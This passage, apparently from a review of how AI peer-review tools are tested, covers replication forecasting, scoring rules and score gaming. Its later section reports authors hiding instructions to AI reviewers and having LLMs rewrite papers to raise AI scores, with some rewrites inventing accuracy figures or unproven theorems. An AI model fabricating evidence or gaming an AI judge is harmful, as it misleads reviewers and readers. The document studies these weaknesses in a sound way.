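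precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

| Seriously flawed papers | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

When serious flaws are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching more errors does. If 2% of papers are seriously flawed, and a tool catches all of them but also flags 10% of the sound papers, only 17% of the papers it flags will be flawed. If it catches 70% of the flawed papers but flags only 1% of the sound ones, that share rises to 59%.

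Nobody knows what share of papers have a serious flaw, and the share depends on what counts as serious. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published machine learning papers, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them and a potentially serious one in 24% to 36%, depending on the venue. Most of the potentially serious mistakes are unconfirmed, and they include some that might only confuse a reader, so the share of papers whose main claim fails is probably lower.

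The false-alarm rate for whole papers is also hard to find. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags that were wrong, which can't be used as *f* in the formula.

An editor can't work out the false-alarm rate from the precision of single criticisms either, because the rate also depends on how many criticisms each review contains and what the editor does with them. If 86% of a tool's criticisms are correct, each review contains four, and the mistakes are independent, then 45% of reviews contain at least one wrong criticism. An editor who rejected papers over any one serious-sounding objection, without checking it, could reject many sound papers even though most of the tool's criticisms were right.

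## Can later replications show which verdicts were right?

A replication can show that a claim is false even if nobody has found a fault in the paper. Testers can therefore check how well an automated reviewer judges whether claims are true by having it estimate the probability that each claim will replicate, then comparing these estimates with the replication results.

The tool has to give its verdict before it has access to the replication result. A tester could pick claims that nobody has yet tried to replicate and wait, but replications take years and models change quickly, so the score might describe a model that nobody uses any more. Using replications that researchers have finished but not published is faster. The tester keeps the results secret, collects the forecasts and scores them all at once.

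The forecast must also be about a definite event, such as a new study of 200 pupils finding significantly higher marks among the walkers. A tester can't score a general statement that the walking study is credible.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, counting a successful replication as 1 and a failed one as 0. Lower scores are better.

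| Claim | Forecast | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk raises marks | 0.8 | Replicated (1) | 0.04 |
| Chewing gum raises marks | 0.4 | Failed (0) | 0.16 |

The tool's Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, 0.10. If both results had gone the other way, the gaps would have been 0.8 and 0.6, and the score would have been 0.50.

Anyone can get a Brier score of 0.25 without reading anything by answering 0.5 every time, because each forecast is off by 0.5 and 0.5² is 0.25, so a useful tool has to score lower. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.33 on average.

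The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that a claim has a chance *p* of replicating but reports *f*, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what they report, and the other is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse.

To see why a tool scored well or badly, testers split the Brier score into three parts:

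Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

In this invented example, a tool gives only two different forecasts for 100 claims, half of which replicate.

| Forecast | Claims | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 0.3 | 50 | 20 (40%) |

*Calibration* is how closely the forecasts match the share of claims that replicate. Each forecast here is off by 0.1, so the calibration error, which is the average squared gap, is 0.01. *Resolution* is how far the groups' replication rates differ from the overall rate of 50%. Each group differs by 0.1, so the resolution, also an average of squares, is 0.01. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall rate *b* and is *b*(1 − *b*), or 0.25 here. The Brier score is the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty: 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.25.

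This tool separates the two groups of claims, but it scores no better than a constant forecast of 0.5 because its overconfidence worsens the score as much as the separation improves it. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 would have had zero calibration error and a score of 0.24.

Good calibration isn't enough on its own. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) points out that a forecast of 0.30 for every study is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them replicate, but doesn't help anyone tell which ones will. That forecast would also get a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.50 every time, so 0.25 is too easy a target when the overall replication rate is far from half.

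### SCORE and its human forecasters

Much of the evidence on replication forecasts comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. They collected forecasts from people and machines and tried to replicate some of the claims.

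*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replication results for 274 claims from 164 papers. A replication counted as a success if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 55.1% of the claims replicated, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once. The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

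Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets ran surveys and *prediction markets*, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 70 cents, the market's forecast is 0.70, and someone who thinks the true chance is 0.80 can expect to profit by buying. The repliCATS project had groups judge each claim, discuss it and judge it again. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the resulting dataset, covers 4,000 claims and 38 ways of combining the group's judgements into one forecast.

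*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS with the results of 37 replications. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, which means that about three times in four, a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't. The median share of correct yes-or-no predictions was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science's figures of 76% and 78% come from the best-performing metric for each method. With only 37 claims, the 95% interval for the 73% figure runs from roughly 57% to 85%. The New York Times (2026) reports a similar result from a larger comparison, in which experts were right on about three-quarters of 132 replications.

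People forecast replications less accurately in some tests. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts for replications of well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. The replication rate predicted in the markets was 70%, and the actual rate was 57%. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, and average survey forecasts at 0.26. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

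Forecasts are still useful when there is no time or money for a replication. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) collected judgements on 100 claims from the early pandemic because governments had to act on some findings before anyone could replicate them.

### SCORE's machine forecasters

Three teams built automated systems for SCORE, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. Their methods included markets in which computer programs trade with each other, models based on features of a paper, and analysis of a paper's argument. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

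The developers designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim, partly because there were few replication results to learn from. The systems' forecasts matched the spread of human judgements moderately well, but a system can do that and still give high forecasts to the wrong claims. The result is a reason to be wary of using agreement with people as a measure, since the systems' forecasts were uninformative even though they imitated human forecasts that were informative.

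Members of one of these teams later let people and trading programs bid in the same markets (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*). The programs had learned from 402 earlier replications, and the test used 30 SCORE claims whose replication results were still unpublished. In most fields, the mixed markets performed as well as or better than markets with only programs.

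That baseline was easy to beat. Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (one of the reviewers uses a pseudonym), point out that the markets with only programs gave all 30 claims a forecast between about 0.62 and 0.76, so they predicted success every time. Each field also had only five claims, too few to rank anything. In psychology, the mean absolute error was 0.378 for people alone and 0.523 for the mixed market. If Chakravorti and colleagues measured errors against outcomes of 0 and 1, a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.5, lower than the mixed market's.

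Mean absolute error is also a poor way to score forecasts because, unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of replicating can expect an error of 0.42 if they forecast 0.7, but only 0.30 if they forecast 1.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a contest in predicting replication results to anyone with an automated method (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). Entrants received several hundred earlier replication results for training, then had to give each of a new set of claims a score from 0 to 1. The Center kept the new results secret until the forecasts were in.

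For each claim, entrants received the article's metadata, the sentence reporting the result and, where available, an effect size and a p-value. One claim, with a p-value of 0.006, was that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time.

The table gives the results of the three rounds, using each team's best set of forecasts. The last two columns give the replication rates for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths of the forecasts.

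| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams below 0.25 | Top fifth | Bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | not given |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

In round 1, every team beat random numbers but lost to a constant forecast of 0.5. Claims replicated about half the time whether the teams had given them high or low scores.

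Predictions were much better in round 2. The replication rate rose steadily with the teams' scores, although claims with the very lowest scores replicated more often than forecast and those with the highest less often. A preprint on the first two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median share of correct predictions from 51% to 63%. It also reports that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on which set of claims is compared.

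Entrants in round 2 could train on the results of round 1, which came from the same programme. Seven new teams had also joined. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the extra data and how much from better methods.

Round 3 tested whether the improvement would hold for claims from a different source, a project on health behaviour separate from SCORE. The teams still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't, but their calibration got worse, and the claims they scored highest replicated much less often than forecast. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to a replication rate about ten percentage points higher than the one in the new set. If every forecast in an otherwise well-calibrated set is 0.1 too high, the Brier score rises by 0.01, enough to move a tool from a passing 0.245 to a failing 0.255.

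The 61% and 29% are also less certain than they look. They pool forecasts from 15 teams, but all the forecasts concern the same 41 claims, so a few surprising replications could change both figures considerably. Reporting each team's best set also slightly overstates the teams' performance, because nobody can know in advance which set will be best.

The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before people rely on them to evaluate research. If half of all claims replicate, a perfectly calibrated tool that splits them into two equal groups would reach 0.20 if about 72% of the claims in one group and 28% in the other replicated. The Center promised a fuller analysis of the challenge for autumn 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

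The challenge tests forecasting, which is only part of reviewing. Nobody scored the teams' reasons, and a tool can forecast well without understanding the study. A low p-value is a useful clue by itself, and *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* reports that forecasts derived from the original p-values predicted replication outcomes well. To find out whether a reviewer's reading of the methods adds anything, a tester should compare the reviewer's score with that of a p-value formula, as well as with 0.25.

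### What a replication proves

A forecasting test treats the replication as the right answer. Several researchers dispute that a single replication can play this role.

The simplest objection is that whether a paper replicated depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions that other researchers had proposed, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from pooling the original and new data, so the original result counted toward its own replication. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the new study's confidence interval. A claim can fail this test because the new effect is larger than the original. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that only one of the 13 definitions is coherent.

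The definition of a successful replication can decide whether a tool looks good. A tool that forecast 0.3 for every paper would have a Brier score of 0.20 under the strictest definition and 0.39 under the most generous. Testers can avoid the worst of this problem by fixing the definition before anyone makes a forecast, but they still have to choose one. Hullman notes that the usual choice, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, is hard to justify rigorously, partly because a researcher can often reach significance just by collecting more data.

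A true claim can also fail to replicate. Suppose the walking study found an effect of six marks but the real effect is three. Tyner and colleagues ran large replications, and the median one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. By a standard approximation, a replication that size has only about a 64% chance of detecting an effect half as big, so more than a third of such replications would count as failures even though the effect exists.

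*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) is a reanalysis of the SCORE data published in PLOS ONE. Its numerical study found that, with sample sizes like SCORE's, the methods for judging success can't reliably reach a conclusion from one original study and one replication. López-Nicolás also combined each original study with its replication to estimate the effect, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, the hypothesis of no effect was rejected for 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's. Many claims that failed to replicate may therefore describe real effects that are smaller than first reported.

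Buzbas and Devezer (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*. They define a result's replicability rate as the share of successes in an endless series of exact repeats. But real repeats are never exact, because the people, places and materials differ, and each version of the study may have its own rate.

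They first consider a series of repeats that all use the same version of a study and so share one success rate, drawn at random from the rates that different versions would have. More repeats measure that version better but give no information about the others. Because the outcomes are correlated, the series provides only as much information as a smaller number of exact repeats, by the same formula that gives the effective size of a panel of reviewers with correlated errors. If the correlation, ρ, is 0.15, then even with 50 repeats, the 95% range of observed success rates is 46% to 100% for a result that replicates 80% of the time on average, and 0% to 54% for one that replicates 20% of the time. These ranges overlap, so we may not be able to tell the two results apart from the data.

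Buzbas and Devezer calculate that if ρ were 0.10, SCORE's 274 results would carry about as much information as 10 exact replications. That figure is not a good reason to dismiss SCORE as a test of forecasters, because it assumes that all 274 results share one rate, whereas separate teams tested different claims. Buzbas and Devezer consider it more realistic to give each experiment its own independent rate, in which case all 274 results count in full.

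Under that more realistic model, though, one yes-or-no result per claim can't show how much the rates differ. If 100 claims each had a 50% chance of replicating, one attempt at each would give about 50 successes, and so would one attempt at each of 100 claims of which half always replicate and half never do. The best possible Brier score is 0.25 for the first set and 0 for the second, so we can't tell whether a tool that scores 0.22 on real claims is close to the best possible score. Real claims can't all have the same chance of replicating, since human forecasters could tell them apart, but only repeated attempts at the same claims would show how much their chances vary.

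### When a false claim replicates

An original study and its replication can share a flaw, such as letting the pupils in the walking study choose whether to walk. Suppose one tool misses this flaw and forecasts a 0.9 chance that the replication will succeed, while another flags it and forecasts 0.2. If the replication succeeds, the tool that missed the flaw has a squared error of 0.01, and the tool that flagged it has one of 0.64.

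Hullman gives examples from machine learning of misleading results that replicate. A model may outperform other models in every replication because its training data included some of the test data, or because nobody tuned the other models properly. Hullman also cites simulations in which a false effect replicates often because measurement error is much larger than sampling error.

The careful tool did confuse whether the claim is true with whether a similar study would give a similar result. It could have given the replication a 0.8 probability of success while reporting that success would prove little. Testers can encourage this by describing the planned replication to the tool and asking for separate probabilities that the claim is true and that the replication will succeed. But only the second is scored, so the test still can't measure how well the tool judges truth.

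How useful a replication is depends on what people want to learn from it. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman found that an exact replication helped to identify results with a strong signal relative to noise. It did not help to decide whether a result had the right direction, presumably because most did, so a replication would rarely change anyone's mind.

Replication is also only loosely related to other signs of quality. The Center for Open Science reports that Abatayo and colleagues found only weak relationships among SCORE's measures of credibility, which include whether a result holds up in a rerun or under a different analysis. A tool that forecasts replications well may therefore be no better than others at finding errors.

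Researchers draw different conclusions from these limits. Devezer (2025), in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, argues that fields in crisis expect far too much of replication experiments. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, want more of them, arguing that each one adds evidence about how reliable a finding is and how strong its effect is. Tyner and colleagues take a position between the two. They warn that a single replication, whether it succeeds or fails, doesn't settle whether a claim is right, and they expect the answer to come from evidence accumulated over many studies.

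### Ranking tools with noisy results

Testers can compare tools' forecasts without knowing whether any particular claim is true, as long as better forecasts tend to score better on the outcomes used. If a claim has a true chance *p* of replicating, the expected Brier score of a forecast *f* is (*f* − *p*)² plus *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is noise from the outcome and is the same for every tool. Over enough claims, the tool whose forecasts are closest to the true chances will therefore score best.

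It can take many replications to tell an accurate tool from an underconfident one. Suppose half of the claims have a 70% chance of replicating and half have a 30% chance. An accurate tool forecasts 70% and 30%, while an underconfident one forecasts 60% and 40%.

| Forecasts | Expected Brier score | Claims needed to show that the accurate tool is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (accurate) | 0.21 | |
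| 0.6 and 0.4 (timid) | 0.22 | about 660 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.25 | about 165 |

The last column gives the number of claims needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. SCORE's 274 claims would be enough to tell the accurate tool from a constant forecast, but not from the timid tool. Round 3 of the challenge, with 41 claims, was too small even for the easier comparison. A tool that correctly gave each claim a 60% or 40% chance of replicating would still do worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 in about a quarter of tests that size. Eight teams beat a score of 0.25 and seven didn't, but this is weak evidence about which teams have the better methods.

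Random errors in replications can also favour overly cautious forecasts if the Brier score is used to measure how well a tool judges truth. Suppose one replication in five gives the wrong answer by chance. Of the claims that a tool correctly gives a 70% chance of being true, only 62% will replicate, so a forecast of 60% will score better than the correct 70%. AUC avoids this problem because errors of this kind move every tool's AUC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, which leaves the ranking of the tools unchanged.

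### When more claims do not help

These calculations assume that errors in the outcomes are unrelated to the forecasts. That assumption fails when replications share the original study's flaws. If many of them repeat its confounds, a tool that marks claims down for confounds will keep scoring worse than one that doesn't, and adding more replications of the same kind will only make testers more confident in the wrong ranking. Testers could instead use replications with a better design, such as a new walking study that assigns pupils to the two groups at random.

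The choice of claims can also distort the test. Tyner and colleagues began with a random sample of 1,500 eligible papers, but researchers started replications for only 198 and completed 164. Their choice depended on cost, time and who was available. Psychology supplied about a quarter of the eligible papers and more than a third of the completed replications. Expensive or slow studies were probably less likely to be replicated, and a tool might judge them less accurately than quick experiments. SCORE also left out qualitative research and claims that something has no effect, so we can't use it to measure how well a tool judges either.

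Old replication results are of little use for testing new models. Chakravorti and colleagues note that the SCORE outcomes have since become public, so a current model's training data may include them, or the model may find them online. The same doubt applies to an early test by Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They had language models simulate participants in 14 studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%, but other researchers had already repeated all 14 studies. Each published set of replications can serve as a fair test only for a short time, until it becomes training data. Somebody then has to pay for new replications to test later models.

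Most fields have few replications. Of the 402 that Chakravorti and colleagues used for training, 252 were in psychology and 99 in economics. The other eight fields had 51 between them, including two in criminology and one in public administration. An editor in a field with so few can look up how well a tool forecasts psychology experiments, but has to assume that its performance carries over to their own field. The challenge gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since the teams' calibration got worse when the claims came from a different project.

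## What happens when authors and developers aim at the measures?

Most tests of automated reviewers use papers whose authors had no reason to write for a high score from such a tool. Authors do have a reason when the score affects which papers a conference accepts. Developers also have a reason to tune their tools to a benchmark when its results affect which tool a conference chooses.

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) apply it to peer review in *Review Arcade*. Even if AI scores reflect a paper's quality now, they may stop doing so once authors write to raise them.

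Hullman takes a more exact version from a 1991 economics paper by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. A journal can't observe some of what it cares about, such as how carefully an author ruled out other explanations, so it rewards what it can observe. Authors then have good reason to move effort from the unmeasured tasks to the measured ones.

Suppose the walking study's author has ten hours left before submitting, and spends *x* hours on presentation and *y* on the method, for instance by collecting the pupils' earlier marks. Let the paper's quality be √*x* + 3√*y*, so that method matters more and each extra hour helps less than the last. An automated reviewer scores only presentation, and its score is √*x*. The author maximises quality plus *w* times the score, where *w* is how much the score matters to the author. The author's best split is *x*/*y* = ((1 + *w*)/3)².

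| Weight on the score (*w*) | Hours on presentation | Hours on method | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

When no author aims at this score, quality is always ten times the score, so a tester who compared the two across many authors would find a correlation of 1. An author with 40 hours who ignores the score, for example, spends four on presentation and 36 on method, for a score of 2 and a quality of 20. But an author with ten hours who gives the score a weight of 8 gets a score of 3 and outranks the 40-hour author, whose paper is more than three times as good.

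If every author had a weight of 8, the ranking would be correct again, because quality would always be twice the score. But every paper would be worse, with quality falling from 10 to 6 for the ten-hour paper and from 20 to 12 for the 40-hour paper. A tester who looked only at the correlation would miss this decline.

A weight of 2 lowers the quality of the ten-hour author's paper by only about a tenth. This fits a conclusion of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that rewards for a measured task should be weaker when they draw effort away from important tasks that are hard to measure.

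### Authors who write for the reviewer

Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Rewriting a paper to get a better review from an AI is harder to police, because conferences generally let authors use AI to improve their writing.

Baumann and colleagues tested how well such rewriting works. They gave a language model the source file of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. The rewrite was automatic, cost about 25 cents a paper and involved no new experiments. They used 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and tried 24 combinations of request, rewriting model and reviewing model. The AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Random variation between reviews can't explain this, since it would lower about as many scores as it raised.

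The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rising by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. AI reviews already resemble one another more than human reviews do, and Baumann and colleagues worry that papers will converge on whatever style the AI reviewers reward, which would disadvantage unconventional research.

It is less clear that style alone raised the scores. The edits added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust". But when Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found a section of invented accuracy figures in one and a new theorem without a proof in another. Some of the 0.45 increase may therefore have come from made-up evidence, and rewarding that is arguably a worse fault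 in a reviewer than favoring confident prose.

Hatzel and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, review and edit each of 984 papers ten times. The papers came from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences. The model also reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly, to measure how much scores change by chance.

| Edits allowed | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
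|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Not specified | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Cosmetic only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Anything, including invented results | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Cosmetic edits raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any edits, so the editing accounts for only about nine percentage points. The "not specified" request was adapted from Baumann and colleagues' request, leaving out the parts that might lead to substantive changes. Hatzel and colleagues report no significant effect from this request, but they used a strict threshold. The result (*p* = 0.012) would have been significant at the usual 5% level, although the effect was tiny.

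Allowing the model to invent results helped no more than cosmetic editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly kept the model from fabricating evidence, or that the reviewer noticed that the model's additions to the methods contradicted the rest of the paper.

Results also depend on which model does the rewriting. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* tested a bolder style on 120 papers with five AI reviewers. Scores rose by 0.38 on average when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. The paper concludes that rhetoric is not a universal way to raise scores.

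More worryingly, it also found that cautious wording lowered scores more than assertive wording raised them. Describing a paper's novelty more assertively raised its score by 0.19 on average, while describing it more cautiously lowered the score by 0.35. The pattern was similar for how broadly a paper stated its findings. An author who takes care not to overclaim would therefore get a lower score. A stricter prompt, which told the reviewers not to reward presentation for its own sake, lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make them less sensitive to rhetoric.

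*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Repeated edits to presentation alone raised AI scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, although the gains levelled off for papers whose experiments had real gaps.

Some of the rewritten papers may be clearer, so this may not all be gaming. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but argue that these rewrites served the AI reviewer's preferences and added no scientific content. Measuring how much is real improvement would require giving both versions to human reviewers who don't know which is which. Hatzel and colleagues recommend such a study but did not run one.

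Authors can also write papers to pass tools that look for errors. They can do this honestly by correcting the errors, but leaving out information works too. The GRIM test, for example, can't find an impossible mean in a paper that doesn't give the number of participants. In Litvak's test, the only planted errors that every system missed were omissions. A journal that punished detectable errors without requiring full reporting would give authors a reason to report less.

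### Developers who build for the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score without improving the reviewer. Using two measures together helps when a trick that raises one score lowers the other, and new test material helps when the trick depends on knowing the old material.

Litvak has published the 100 planted errors, the altered papers and the systems' reports so that others can build on them. Zubeldia and colleagues have also released the errors they used and the judges' decisions. This lets other researchers check the results, but a developer could also tune a tool to those errors, or a model could learn the answers in training.

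Tuning can inflate a detection rate even when nobody intends it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a tool on the same 100 errors and keeps the best, and each version would catch 60% of such errors in the long run. By chance, a version's result on 100 errors typically differs from 60% by about five percentage points. If the 20 results are independent, the best will average about 69%. Versions of one tool tend to catch the same errors, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the best will average about 66%. On 100 new errors, the chosen version should drop back to about 60%.

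Zubeldia and colleagues guarded against this by freezing the test version of Skepthical on 21 April 2026, the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, and changing none of its prompts or models in response to the results. But Skepthical still has another advantage, because the benchmark plants errors of the same four types that its modules cover, namely citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. The match needn't be deliberate, since people who think certain errors matter will naturally both build a tool to find them and test for them. But a team with no stake in the tool might have chosen other types.

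New papers are easy to get. Yang and colleagues have automated the collection of recent preprints for their test, so anyone can rerun it as new papers appear. For error-catching, testers would also have to plant new errors each time and keep them private until the test ended.

Developers who train a reviewer on human reviews are aiming at a different measure, agreement with people. This training should bring the tool's scores closer to human ones and help it predict acceptance, whether or not it finds more faults. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 human reviews, was one of the two small models that caught almost none of Zubeldia and colleagues' planted errors. The training may not be the cause, because the other small model was built specifically to detect errors and did no better. A test on planted errors reveals this failure whatever its cause. Papers that a committee accepted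 and the authors later withdrew over serious errors would be an even more direct test, because a tool that had only learned to imitate the committee would tend to accept them too.

Some developers might instead train a tool to get high ratings from an AI judge of review quality. The tool might manage this through wording alone. *Judging a Review by its Cover* found that rewording human reviews without changing their content raised one judge's ratings of comprehensiveness by 0.38 and of fairness by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 5. One of two measures of how actionable a review is rose by 0.29 on the same scale, and the other hardly changed. A tester can check for this effect by having the judge also rate reworded copies of the tool's reviews.

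The simplest way to raise a tool's detection rate is probably to have it make more objections. The obvious measure to pair with the detection rate is the share of objections that are wrong, but developers can lower that share by adding objections that are almost certain to be correct. If three of a tool's ten objections are wrong, its error rate is 30%. Adding 20 trivial but correct remarks, such as notes on typing mistakes, lowers the rate to 10%, although the author still has to deal with the same three wrong objections.

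Something like this happened with GPT-5.5 in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, though not by design. On the machine learning papers, the one-sentence request produced more wrong objections than the detailed instructions did, but a smaller share of its objections were wrong. Testers can prevent padding by reporting the number of wrong objections per paper and giving credit only for correct objections that matter.

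Testers can also limit how many objections a tool may make. The benchmark in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* normally allows five per paper, but the limit gives developers a new target. If two human referees made the same good criticism, the benchmark lists it twice, because its developers regard the agreement as a sign that the point is important. A tool limited to five criticisms can therefore raise its score most by guessing what several referees will say. A developer who aimed at that would produce a tool that repeats what human referees already notice. Testers could detect this by also counting the correct criticisms that no human made.

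### Must a tool resist gaming before anyone uses it?

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences shouldn't automate reviews until the tools preserve the variety of opinion among reviewers and nobody can raise a score through trivial manipulation that doesn't improve the science. They regard these two conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and want conferences to test a tool by attacking it before it influences any decision. People can manipulate human reviewers too, but Baumann and colleagues reply that a trick that works on one person doesn't carry over to the rest, whereas a single rewrite can raise the scores that several AI models give.

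Hullman agrees that gaming is a serious concern but doesn't think automated reviewers must be resistant to it before anyone uses them. In Hullman's view, no small, stable set of signals captures scientific quality, so authors can game any reviewer that relies on such signals, and a tool that nobody can game will never arrive.

Hullman instead proposes that developers state what a signal measures, what it misses, how reviewers may misread it and how authors may adapt to it. One example is a tool that flags claims that hold up under only a few of the possible analyses of the data. In the statement for this tool, Hullman warns that authors may avoid methods whose gains vary with the test conditions, and that such a filter might have discouraged early work on large language models.

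Hullman disagrees with Baumann and colleagues less than it seems. Hullman shows that any proxy-based tool can be gamed, but Baumann and colleagues ask only that a tool not be "trivially" manipulable. A tool could meet that condition if an expert needed weeks of work to raise a score by a tenth of a point.

But Baumann and colleagues don't say how large a gain, or how cheap an attack, would count as trivial, though a gain of 0.45 points for 25 cents presumably does. The five reviewers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* might pass if GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and fail if Claude Opus 4.8 did. A tool could also pass this year and fail next year, when authors have better models, so conferences would have to repeat the test.

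Hullman's proposal has a different weakness. Stating the likely distortions doesn't prevent them, and it shows authors what they can exploit. Baumann and colleagues' proposal has the same problem, because they also want conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use, which would let authors practise on the same reviewer that will judge them. But secrecy would give only limited protection, because Yang and colleagues found that edits tailored to one model also worked on another.

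### Checks of integrity and judgements of worth

The harm from gaming depends on how people use the tool. Hullman distinguishes two uses. *Integrity filtering* checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance whether the cited works exist, the text is original and the authors' code produces the reported numbers. These checks set a minimum standard that a bad paper can also meet. *Epistemic filtering* judges how credible or valuable the research is from detectable signs, such as whether the authors registered their plan in advance or whether the result replicates.

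Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to basic integrity checks, but objects when developers move from these to judging the worth of research without stating their assumptions. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link detectable signals to research quality and found that they often don't clearly separate checking integrity from judging worth.

Authors who try to pass an integrity check often fix the problem it tests for. The easiest way to pass a check for invented references is to cite real ones, and the easiest way to pass a check of the walking study's subtraction is to correct the 8 to a 6. Aiming at signs of worth, by contrast, can change what people study. For example, a journal that favours preregistered work encourages questions that researchers can specify fully in advance, at the expense of exploratory research. Favouring replicable results also has a drawback, because false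 claims can replicate too.

Signs of worth can also conflict. Hullman's example is Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate. A filter that rewarded accuracy would have ranked it lower.

Hullman argues that leaving the final decision to a person doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers who are short of time tend to rely too much on what a tool shows them.

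An editor who returns the walking study so that its author can correct the subtraction is using the check for integrity. If the editor instead ranks submissions by how many such errors a tool finds, the check becomes a measure of worth, and authors have a reason to prefer studies with few numbers in them.

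## Which measures should decide whether a tool is used?

No single measure can decide whether a tool is used, because the harm from a mistake depends on who receives the tool's output and whether anyone can correct it. An author can dismiss a wrong objection in minutes, but if software rejects papers by itself, nobody checks the decision before it takes effect. Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a particular failing of peer review, finding an AI use that might remedy it, and choosing safeguards and tests to fit that use.

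### An author checking a draft

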